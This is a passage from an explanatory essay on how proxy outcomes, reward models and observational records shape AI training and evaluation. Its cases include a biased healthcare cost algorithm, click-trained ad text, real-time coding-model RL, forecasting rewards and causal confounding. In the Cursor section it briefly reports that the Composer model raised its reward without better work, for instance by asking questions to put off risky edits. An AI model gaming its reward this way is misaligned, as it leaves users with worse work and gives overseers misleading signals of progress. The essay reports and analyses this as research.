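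Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the new apps are worse or people simply have no more time to find and try them than before. They conclude that the extra apps brought little benefit to consumers, but ratings and downloads are imperfect evidence of benefit. An app with nine users would count as a failure even if it saved each of them an hour a day. The marketplaces also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where coding assistants may help most.

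The choice of level is therefore a trade-off. Commits are plentiful and respond within weeks, whereas the effect on releases builds up slowly and is harder to estimate. OpenAI's Codex, used as a supervised agent, increased commits by 94%. The estimated increase in releases was 0.2%, with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be a gain or a loss of several per cent. A developer who looked only at commits would think Codex a great success, but would need far more data to know whether it affected releases.

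### Validity

A measure is valid if it captures what people want to know. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that people can't directly observe many important qualities, such as how good a teacher is, and have to infer them from something they can observe. Many American school districts, for example, infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores, which assumes that the scores capture what good teaching does.

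Even accurate records can produce a wrong measurement. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over monthly periods counted from the date of the claim. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period. The system could then treat two months' pay as a monthly wage of £2,000 and deny the person benefits they needed.

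More data doesn't fix a systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach model a measurement of someone's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors are random and average to zero, the mean of many measurements gets closer to the truth. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and men do so by more. A researcher who averaged a million profiles would get a very precise figure that was too high, and would overestimate the difference between the sexes.

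Automatic tests of code have the same problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents on real problems from open-source projects. Four experienced maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to criticism as a human programmer would, so the result is better evidence about what the tests measure than about what coding agents can do.

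Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution to the same problem may fail them.

Maintainers' decisions to merge code are also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) recounts a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, in which Tsay and colleagues found that knowing the project's maintainers raised a contributor's chances of acceptance more than including tests did. Later work on 1,210 merged bug fixes found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards. A company that wants reliable software would also need to record how often the software breaks.

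### Medical cost as a stand-in for illness

The study by Obermeyer and colleagues shows how much harm an accurate but unsuitable measure can do. American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. They apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

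The researchers examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. It didn't use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

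The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Checking the predictions against actual costs would have shown little sign of bias.

The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

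These results are consistent because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to differences in how doctors perceive them. If two people have the same illnesses and one can't get to her appointments, her care will cost less, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rank her as needing less help.

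To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the share of patients automatically identified for the programme who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the predicted outcome: total costs, costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile, using data kept out of training.

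| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Emergency and hospital costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it had learned to predict, but the differences were modest. The models differed much more in who got help, and the Black share of those helped nearly doubled between the first model and the last.

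The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then used the same data and training method to predict a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement had done little to correct the error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

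There was some reason to predict cost, since one aim of these programmes is to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a measure of how much care people use. That is true if the test is meant to check use of care. But if the programme is for people who need care, the conventional test is to compare cost with illness, and cost fails that test.

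The number of chronic conditions has weaknesses too. Records include a condition only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who rarely see a doctor may be sicker than they appear. The count also doesn't show who would benefit most from extra care, since some very ill patients may be beyond the programme's help. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but checking this would require measuring the programme's own effect.

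The hospital's cost data were objective in the ordinary sense, because two accountants adding up the same bills would get the same total. But nobody can tell from the bills whether cost was the right outcome to predict, because that depends on what the programme is for.

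## Training a model on measured outcomes

Once developers have chosen an outcome, they still have to train the model on records of it. A labeller can compare any two answers, but a record covers only what someone actually did. If a shop ran one advertisement last spring, its accounts show how many people clicked on it, but not how many would have clicked on a different one. The result may also arrive weeks later, after many other decisions. Developers have tried to address these problems by fitting a reward model to old records, collecting new records from users every few hours, scoring forecasts against events that have already happened, and replaying recorded decisions in a simulator.

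### Fitting a reward model to past results

Advertisers on Facebook can have a language model suggest other versions of an ad's text. They can edit or ignore the suggestions, and run up to five versions. Meta first trained a small model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to imitate ads that people and a larger model had rewritten following instructions such as "make clear". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained the model on click rates, the share of views that lead to a click, and named the result AdLlama.

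The click rates came from an older Meta tool. Advertisers wrote several versions of an ad themselves, and the tool measured which one attracted the most clicks. The versions had the same picture, title and target audience, and differed only in their text. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each. They paired versions of the same ad, marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, and fitted a reward model to the resulting 7 million or so pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. The method is the same as in RLHF, except that the preferences come from the clicks of thousands of Facebook users instead of from labellers.

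The researchers also trained a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at telling which of two similar texts would do better. A likely reason is that an ad's click rate depends heavily on things other than its text. Ads for restaurants and ads for houses attract very different numbers of clicks, so a model can predict raw rates fairly well just by identifying what is for sale. That doesn't help a system that only chooses the words. Both ads in a pair have the same product, picture and audience settings, so only the text can explain the difference in their click rates.

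Even so, the reward model picked the better of two new texts only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, partly because the labels are noisy. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, and each gets 2,000 views. On average they would receive 60 and 64 clicks, but chance typically moves each count by about 8. The worse text would get more clicks about 36% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would fail to match more than a third of such labels. Meta's system also selected which viewers saw each version, so some of the differences in clicks may come from the viewers instead of the text.

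The policy then learned to write texts that score well on the reward model:

objective = average reward − β × drift − α × length

Length is the number of tokens in the text, and α sets how heavily training penalises it. Jiang and colleagues added this term because the model had started writing ads that were too long. Even with the drift penalty, after a certain number of training steps the click-based reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide which version of the model to release, the researchers used a second reward model, fitted to different data, and a small round of human preference labels.

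Between February and April 2024, Meta ran a ten-week A/B test on 34,849 American advertisers. It gave about half of them AdLlama and the other half the imitation model that AdLlama had started from. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), roughly a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the gain could be trivial or twice the estimate. The unadjusted click rates, each group's total clicks divided by its total views, differ more, at 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

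This is good evidence that training on clicks worked better than imitation alone. It doesn't show that clicks make a better reward than labellers' preferences, because no group of advertisers used a model trained on preference labels.

Most advertisers want purchases more than clicks. Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a proxy and explain that purchases are too rare to train on. If one in fifty people who click makes a purchase, 2,000 views at a click rate of 3% produce 60 clicks and about one purchase, far too few to rank two texts. A text that promises too much could attract clicks but lose sales, and neither the reward nor the A/B test would measure the loss.

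Some developers train models on sales. *RELATE* (2026) describes an ad-writing system whose reward includes the purchase rate and the quality and variety of the text. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that learned from completed sales how to rank potential customers for a company's sales staff. In a 160-day A/B test, the system increased sales by 4.7% in one province (p = 0.047) and 8.7% in another (p = 0.002). Each salesperson made only about two extra sales in that time, but the goods were expensive.

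### What a ranking leaves out

The label on a pair of ads records which did better but not by how much. Click rates of 3.3% and 3.1% produce the same label as 6% and 1%. The missing information matters little for Meta's AdLlama, which only has to write the better version of a given ad. But an advertiser deciding whether an ad is worth its price needs the click rate, and an operator deciding whether to let a robot move needs the probability of an accident.

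Training on rankings can even damage probabilities that a model already had right, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. Suppose, for example, that a robot pushes a cube towards a target. The cube stops short half the time and slides past the other half, so it never stops on the target. After each push, a truthful judge reads two descriptions and picks the one nearer to what happened. "On target" beats "stopped short" whenever the cube slides past, and it beats "slid past" whenever the cube stops short, so each of the three outcomes wins half its comparisons. If developers apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the model's own probabilities, the best fit gives each outcome a probability of one third, including the one that never happens. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this.

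Shi and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it mustn't touch. For each situation, they ran 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which gave them the exact frequency of each of 12 possible outcomes. They trained a small language model until its estimates of danger in new situations were wrong by only 2.4 percentage points on average. Training it further on truthful comparisons moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that none of the 80 combinations had produced. Almost no probability moved when they used the same comparisons with a formula that accounts for how the judge chooses, so the fault was in the original formula.

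The practical damage was smaller than one might expect from those numbers. The model still mostly ranked dangerous situations above safe ones, but it overestimated the danger. At the safety threshold that had worked before, it wrongly refused to push in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. A higher threshold fixed this, but choosing one required the true frequencies, and developers use comparisons to avoid collecting those. The model had given some of the misplaced probability to physically impossible outcomes, and when the researchers removed these from the list, the average loss from bad decisions fell below one percentage point. The experiment covered one simulated task and one small model, and its judge compared descriptions of what might happen, whereas Meta compared click rates it had measured. A developer who needs probabilities would still do better to train on measured frequencies.

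### Learning from live use

Meta trained AdLlama in a single round on ads that people had written, without using the results of AdLlama's own ads. The human-written ads are off-policy data, meaning data that doesn't come from the current version of the model, while a model's own recent output is on-policy data.

Off-policy data contains a different mix of answers from the one the new model would give. Developers can correct for that by weighting each record:

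weight = probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the old one

In the sleep example, the old model gave the short answer 60% of the time and the long one 40%, with rewards of 1 and 2 respectively. Suppose the developers want to estimate the average reward of a new model that gives the long answer 90% of the time, without running it. They count each long answer 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times and each short one 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 times. This gives the correct average, 0.4 × 2.25 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.17 × 1 ≈ 1.9. But if the old model gave some answer 1% of the time and the new one gives it 50% of the time, each record of it counts 50 times, and a few lucky results can dominate the estimate. If the old model never gave the answer, the developers have no records of it to weight.

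Cursor, which makes a code editor, avoids most of this by collecting new data several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an article by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that the company published in March 2026, describes how it trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with Composer in the editor, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version on standard tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

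Speed matters because a change that helps one version of the model may not help a later one. Suppose an early version of Composer makes very small edits, and users are happier when the edits are a little larger. Training on those reactions makes the edits larger. If Cursor then kept training on the same reactions, it would keep rewarding larger edits even after they had become too large, because the old version never made edits big enough for users to complain about. With fresh data, users' complaints lower the reward. Jackson and colleagues say more generally that off-policy training raises the chance of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

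Cursor doesn't rely only on simulated coding tasks because, although a computer that runs commands is easy to simulate, the person giving the instructions is not. Using real users avoids that problem, but their reactions vary for reasons unrelated to the code. Even with on-policy data, Cursor needs large batches before it sees progress.

In an A/B test, the updated Composer's edits were more likely to stay in the user's code (+2.28%), users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%), and the model responded faster (latency −10.3%). Cursor reported these results itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measure user reactions and are probably close to what Cursor rewarded, so they are weak evidence that the code improved. An edit with a bug may stay because nobody has noticed the bug. Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, such as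 by asking questions to put off risky edits.

The five-hour cycle limits which outcomes Cursor can use. Users usually react within an hour, but a bug may take a month to show up. By then, Cursor could have replaced the model more than 100 times, and the record of the bug would be off-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect user feedback to take longer as Composer takes on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

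### Waiting for events to resolve

Training a model on its forecasts could mean waiting months for thousands of events to resolve. *Future-as-Label* describes a method called Foresight Learning, which avoids the wait by using events that have already happened and hiding the results from the model.

The researchers started with a collection of dated news articles. For each example, they chose a cutoff date, and an automated system used only articles from before that date to write a yes-or-no question about something that might happen later. The model they were training, Qwen3-32B, received the question and earlier articles, reasoned about them and gave a probability. A separate language model with access to later news determined whether the event had happened. It wasn't shown the forecasts, so the forecasting model couldn't influence it. All the questions were about events after the end of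 Qwen's pretraining data, so Qwen couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. The researchers trained Qwen on 5,120 questions with cutoff dates between July 2024 and January 2025, and tested it on questions from February 2025 onwards.

The reward for a forecast p is the log score:

reward = log(p) if the event happens, log(1 − p) if it doesn't

Suppose one forecast gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, and each is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, they score −0.11 and −0.51. If it doesn't, they score log(0.1) = −2.30 and log(0.4) = −0.92. The 0.9 forecast scores 0.41 higher when the event happens and 1.39 lower when it doesn't, so it has the better average score only if the true probability is above about 77%. More generally, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability.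 Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and training on them teaches a model how often events happen, which a ranking leaves out.

Under the log score, a forecast of 0 for an event that happens would score minus infinity, so the researchers restrict forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes the worst possible score −6.9. *AlphaBet* (2026), another paper on training forecasting models, notes that a log score with a floor on its probabilities is no longer exactly proper. This matters only for extremely likely or unlikely events.

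A single score is hard to learn from, because it depends on the difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the reasoning. The researchers therefore have the model make four forecasts for each event and compare them with each other:

advantage = score of this forecast − average score of the four

Suppose the forecasts are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the event doesn't happen. The scores are −2.30, −0.92, −0.92 and −0.36, and their average is −1.12. The advantages are then −1.18, +0.21, +0.21 and +0.77. Training makes the reasoning that led to 0.3 more likely and the reasoning that led to 0.9 less likely. If the outcome is a surprise, all four forecasts score badly, but the model learns only from the differences between them. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. If the event really had a 90% chance and didn't happen, the update pushes the model in the wrong direction,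 and only a large number of other events can correct it.

The researchers tested the model on 500 questions from the same automated system and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. They measured the Brier score, the average of (p − result)², where p is the forecast probability and the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, the failed forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.36. They also measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten groups and comparing each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures.

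| | Qwen3-32B before training | Qwen3-32B after training | Qwen3-235B, a larger model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| Calibration error, Metaculus questions | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.191 |
| Brier score, automated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 |
| Calibration error, automated questions | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.170 |

The improvement is large, but the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Part of the gain may also come from the model learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen. If 30% of them happened, a model that always answered 30% would score 0.21 without reading any news. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained in a similar way gave low probabilities much more often than the model they started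 from.

The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the platform used to generate the training data, so they have a commercial interest in the method. They have published the data and the trained model, so others can check the results. They trained the model offline, using only events that were over before training began. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports a live version, in which the model forecasts open questions and receives its reward after they resolve. The model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight consecutive days of training.

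The scoring rule used in training affects what a model learns, though not by much for yes-or-no questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the model trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error on 965 new questions, and the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score. The choice of rule matters more when the model has to name an answer, such as the winner of a prize. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that the Brier score gave little reward for a correct answer if the model's confidence was low. Adding a point for being correct made the model more willing to guess on hard questions and improved its accuracy.

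Software projects also keep records that show how earlier decisions turned out. When a programmer fixes a bug, the fix often shows which earlier change introduced it. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the companies Cognition and Applied Compute trained to find such bugs in the code as it stood before the fix. In the companies' own tests, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs from the same collection as its training examples, but was well behind it on bugs from Cognition's own code. The collection can include only bugs that somebody found and fixed.

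### Replaying recorded decisions

A forecast is a single decision with its own result, but a company's quarterly profit results from thousands of decisions, some good and some bad. Working out which of them deserve the credit or the blame is called credit assignment, and AI researchers have struggled with it at least since Marvin Minsky wrote about it in 1961. The simplest approach gives every decision in a profitable quarter the same credit, so it rewards the bad ones too.

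*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies the problem in a simulated business called SMB Bench. A language model spends 90 simulated days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler, which sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants. Each morning, the model starts a new conversation with only its notes and the company's records. It checks suppliers' prices, places orders and updates its notes. The simulator calculates profit once, at the end.

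Many of the effects are delayed. If the wholesaler delivers less than a restaurant ordered, the restaurant gradually orders less over the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short lose the wholesaler two-thirds of that restaurant's business. The model can prevent this by turning on protection for a customer, which makes the wholesaler buy missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Protection uses up cash that the model also needs for new stock. Sales records can also understate demand, because shoppers can't buy a product that is out of stock.

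Bansal and colleagues ran 16 leading models on 18 versions of the task. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. A program that followed experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795.

The models often noticed a problem without acting on it. The researchers examined 323 quarters, from nine of the models, in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In only 12 (3.7%) did it also protect all six customers within three mornings. The 3.7% understates how well the models did, because some had protected everyone from the start and had nothing left to change. But Grok 4.7 wrote down the connection in 26 quarters and didn't act in time in any of them. Models also stocked less than 60% of the demand they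 had forecast in 107 of the 136 cases where they wrote a forecast down.

The researchers used the simulator to check whether acting on the notes would have helped. They returned to mornings when GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted that it should order more, placed those orders and simulated the rest of the quarter. This raised the final value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

They used the same ability to replay a quarter to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They took a recorded quarter in which one of the leading models ran the business, chose a morning between day 60 and day 85, and restored the business exactly as it had been. Qwen then ran the rest of the quarter four times. The four attempts and the original had the same history and the same later shoppers and supplier problems, so any difference in profit came from decisions made from that morning on. The training data was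 on-policy because Qwen learned from its own decisions, even though another model had produced the starting position.

An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it finished without errors and made more profit than the original, and 0 otherwise. The advantage compares that reward with the average of the four:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / average reward

If one attempt out of four succeeds, it gets an advantage of +3 and the others each get −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that morning. The table shows four attempts from day 60 of a quarter that originally ended with a loss of $3,632.

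| | Ordered on days 60–62 | Missing from deliveries | Spent at the local market | Profit for the quarter | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 1,364 kg | 19 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 | +1 |
| Attempt 2 | 956 kg | 30 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 | +1 |
| Attempt 3 | 667 kg | 110 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 | −1 |
| Attempt 4 | 642 kg | 60 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 | −1 |

The model ordered more at the start in the successful attempts. In attempt 3, it turned protection off, and in attempt 4 it ran out of cash. Replay narrows the search for the cause from 90 mornings to 30 or fewer, but it doesn't pinpoint the cause. Every decision in attempt 1 gets the same credit, including any mistakes, and training depends on other attempts to correct them. A real wholesaler couldn't use this method without an accurate simulator, because it can't repeat the same month four times.

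Like the labels on Meta's pairs of ads, this reward discards the size of the difference. Bansal and colleagues had tried using profit in dollars and found that it rewarded poor attempts. An attempt that ended in an error counted as a loss of $65,000. If the other three attempts each lost $20,000, they were still far above the average and received a large positive advantage, even when the original quarter had done much better. Over the same 16 starting positions, the share of attempts that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with the simple reward. The two training methods also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

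Two shortcuts also failed. The researchers first tried rewarding each morning's onion order separately. The model's orders scored better, but profit for the whole quarter fell because products share delivery trucks and cash, and unsold stock ages from one morning to the next. They also trained an earlier Qwen model to copy 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable quarters of the leading models. It became much better at predicting those models' next actions, but when it ran the business itself, 17 of 24 attempts ended early in errors and none beat the original model. Copying may have failed because the records contained the leading models' actions but not the reasoning behind them.

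Other developers use hints to assign credit to individual steps. A coding task can involve hundreds of actions, and Cursor points out that a single mistake barely changes the final reward. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the step that went wrong, such as a list of available tools. The hint changed a teacher model's output probabilities, and Cursor trained Composer to match them at that step only. Researchers at Princeton take such hints from users' replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. If a user writes that the assistant should have checked a file first, a language model turns the complaint into a short hint for training. In a test with a simulated student, combining this method with good-or-bad rewards raised a score for how well the answers suited the student from 0.17 to 0.76 in eight training steps.

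Bansal and colleagues tested their trained model on a business it hadn't seen and compared it with the untrained version under the same instructions. Each ran 12 quarters. After only 64 training attempts, the model acted more consistently. The average number of times it switched off a customer's protection partway through a quarter fell from 5.8 to 1.0, and quarters with losses of more than $10,000 fell from three to one. The model recognised the effects of empty shelves in 85% of cases before training and 86% after. Training therefore seems to have improved how the model used its knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

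The effect on profit is much less clear. The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495 a quarter, an improvement of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133. The 95% interval runs from a decline of about $730 to an improvement of about $3,710. One reason for the small gain is that the model kept its promises to customers but didn't plan ahead and order enough stock to do so cheaply. It spent $11,868 a quarter at the local market, about 90% of it on goods for which it had passed up affordable wholesale offers. GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 a quarter there.

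The other reason is that results vary a great deal from quarter to quarter. The trained model's ranged from a profit of $984 to a loss of $12,657. On the business the researchers used for development, the trained model was ahead by $1,203, but only because one of the untrained model's quarters ended in an error and counted as a loss of $25,000. Among the quarters that both models finished, the untrained one did slightly better. If the true gain is about $1,500, each model would need around 28 quarters on the test business, or seven simulated years, to distinguish it clearly from chance.

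## Finding out what the system caused

Bansal and colleagues could run the same month of business four times because the business existed only in a simulator. A hospital treats each patient once. If a patient follows an AI assistant's advice and recovers, nobody sees the counterfactual, which is how she would have done without it. The assistant's effect is the difference between the two outcomes:

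effect = outcome with the system − outcome without it

A patient's recovery is no evidence that the assistant helped if she would have recovered anyway, however accurately the hospital recorded it. A developer who rewards an assistant for every recovery is partly rewarding it for advising people who were never very ill. Researchers can't observe how the same patient would have done both with and without the assistant, so they estimate effects for groups, using other people to stand in for the missing outcomes, though it is hard to find people who are similar enough.

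### When the sickest patients get the assistant

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients, 1,000 with severe cases and 1,000 with mild ones. Its doctors consult an AI medical assistant for 800 of the severe cases and 200 of the mild ones. The table shows how many patients had a bad outcome.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 160 of 800 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Mild cases | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
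| All cases | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |

Patients did better with the assistant in both groups, but in the totals the assistant appears to more than double the risk. This is because doctors used it mainly for severe cases, which go badly more often no matter who gives the advice. Severity affected both the use of the assistant and the outcome, and the resulting distortion is called confounding. A developer who trained a model on the totals would teach it that consulting the assistant is dangerous.

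The correction is to keep the rates for severe and mild cases separate, and then average them using the same mix of patients for both columns. Half of this hospital's patients are severe cases, so the rates become:

with the assistant: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

without it: 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 3% = 14%

By this calculation, the assistant prevents three bad outcomes per hundred patients, but that holds only if severity was the only relevant difference between the patients who got the assistant and those who didn't. Suppose some severe patients were too confused to describe their symptoms, so doctors consulted the assistant for them less often. Say 35% of confused patients have a bad outcome and 15% of the other severe patients do, with or without the assistant. If 200 of the 800 severe patients with the assistant were confused, that group would have 70 + 90 = 160 bad outcomes. If 100 of the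 200 without it were confused, that group would have 35 + 15 = 50. An assistant that has no effect on severe cases could therefore produce the numbers in the table.

The hospital could also correct for confusion if someone had recorded it. No calculation can show that the list of confounders is complete, so people who know the disease have to judge that, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The correction also needs patients of each kind both with and without the assistant. If doctors had used the assistant for every severe case, there would be no severe cases without it to compare. The hospital also has to record severity before anyone consults the assistant, because an assistant that orders more tests might make mild cases look severe in the records.

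### Letting chance decide

The surest way to deal with unrecorded confounders is to assign the assistant at random. If a coin toss had decided whether each of the 2,000 patients got the assistant, each group would have had about 500 severe and 500 mild cases. At the rates in the table, there would have been about 110 bad outcomes with the assistant and 140 without it, so the totals would give the right answer without correction. The coin tosses would also have split the confused patients about evenly, even though nobody knew who they were. Chance would still leave the size of the effect uncertain, since with 1,000 patients in each group the 95% interval for the three-point improvement runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. Measuring an effect on rarer outcomes takes many more patients.

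Randomising individuals works badly when they affect one another. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of systems that learn to make medical decisions, notes that giving one person an appointment can delay another's. Suppose the assistant gets its patients earlier scans in a hospital with only one scanner. Patients without the assistant then wait longer and do worse, so the trial exaggerates the benefit, and giving everyone the assistant might help nobody. Meta's A/B test of AdLlama may have had a mild version of this problem, because advertisers in both groups could have competed for the same people's clicks.

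One remedy is to randomise whole hospitals. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes an experiment in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It compares two strategies for adding the drug vasopressin in septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors either add it while the dose of the patient's other blood-pressure drugs is still low or wait until that dose is four times as high. Every hospital follows one strategy at a time and switches between them during the trial, so the comparison can't be distorted by patients in the same hospital receiving different strategies side by side. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The drawback is that 13 hospitals provide far fewer independent comparisons than thousands of patients would.

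People also refuse their random assignments, as METR's programmers did when they declined to work without AI. In the vasopressin trial, each doctor decides whether to follow the hospital's current strategy. Zhao observes that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a system's recommendations, so a trial tests the person and the system together. Suppose the assistant prevents three bad outcomes per hundred patients when doctors consult it, but they consult it for only 60% of the patients assigned to it. The trial will show about 1.8 fewer bad outcomes per hundred patients. That is the right figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant, if its own doctors would behave the same way. Dropping the patients whose doctors ignored the assistant brings confounding back, because those doctors may have had reasons for ignoring it.

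Some comparisons are unethical, such as telling half of a hospital's patients to ignore chest pain in order to measure the harm. The vasopressin trial is acceptable because doctors don't know which strategy is better. According to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, neither of the two major randomised trials of adding vasopressin was conclusive, and the threshold in the 2021 guideline comes from expert practice. Where the stakes are low, researchers can randomise freely. Zhao describes trials of phone-based health coaching that randomise the same person many times. Before randomising intensive care patients to a new way of dosing, a hospital would want some evidence of benefit, and the only evidence available is usually old records.

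### Judging a new policy from old records

Estimating how well a policy would do from records of a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. For a single decision, the method is the same weighting as in the sleep example. A stay in hospital involves many decisions, so the weights for all of them have to be multiplied together:

weight of a patient's record = (new policy's probability of the recorded treatment / old policy's probability of it), multiplied over every decision

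estimated value of the new policy = average of (weight × outcome) over all the records

With enough records, this gives the right answer if the old policy sometimes did everything the new one would do and the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. The number of records needed can be very large. Suppose each patient's treatment involves ten decisions with two options each, doctors have chosen each option half the time, and the new policy always specifies a single option. A doctor's choices match the new policy's at all ten decisions with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each matching record has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other record has a weight of zero. Of 10,000 patients, only about ten would count toward the estimate. One more death among those ten would raise the estimated death rate by roughly ten percentage points.

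The number of matching records falls much less if the new policy is close to the old one. When doctors already make the new policy's choice 90% of the time, about 35% of records match at all ten decisions. Off-policy evaluation is therefore better at assessing small changes to current practice than the radical changes people would most like to know about.

Researchers often divide by the total of the weights instead of the number of records. In the example, the estimate is then the average outcome of the ten matching patients. This version varies less from sample to sample, but its bias can be dangerous when the matching patients are unusual.

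### The AI Clinician

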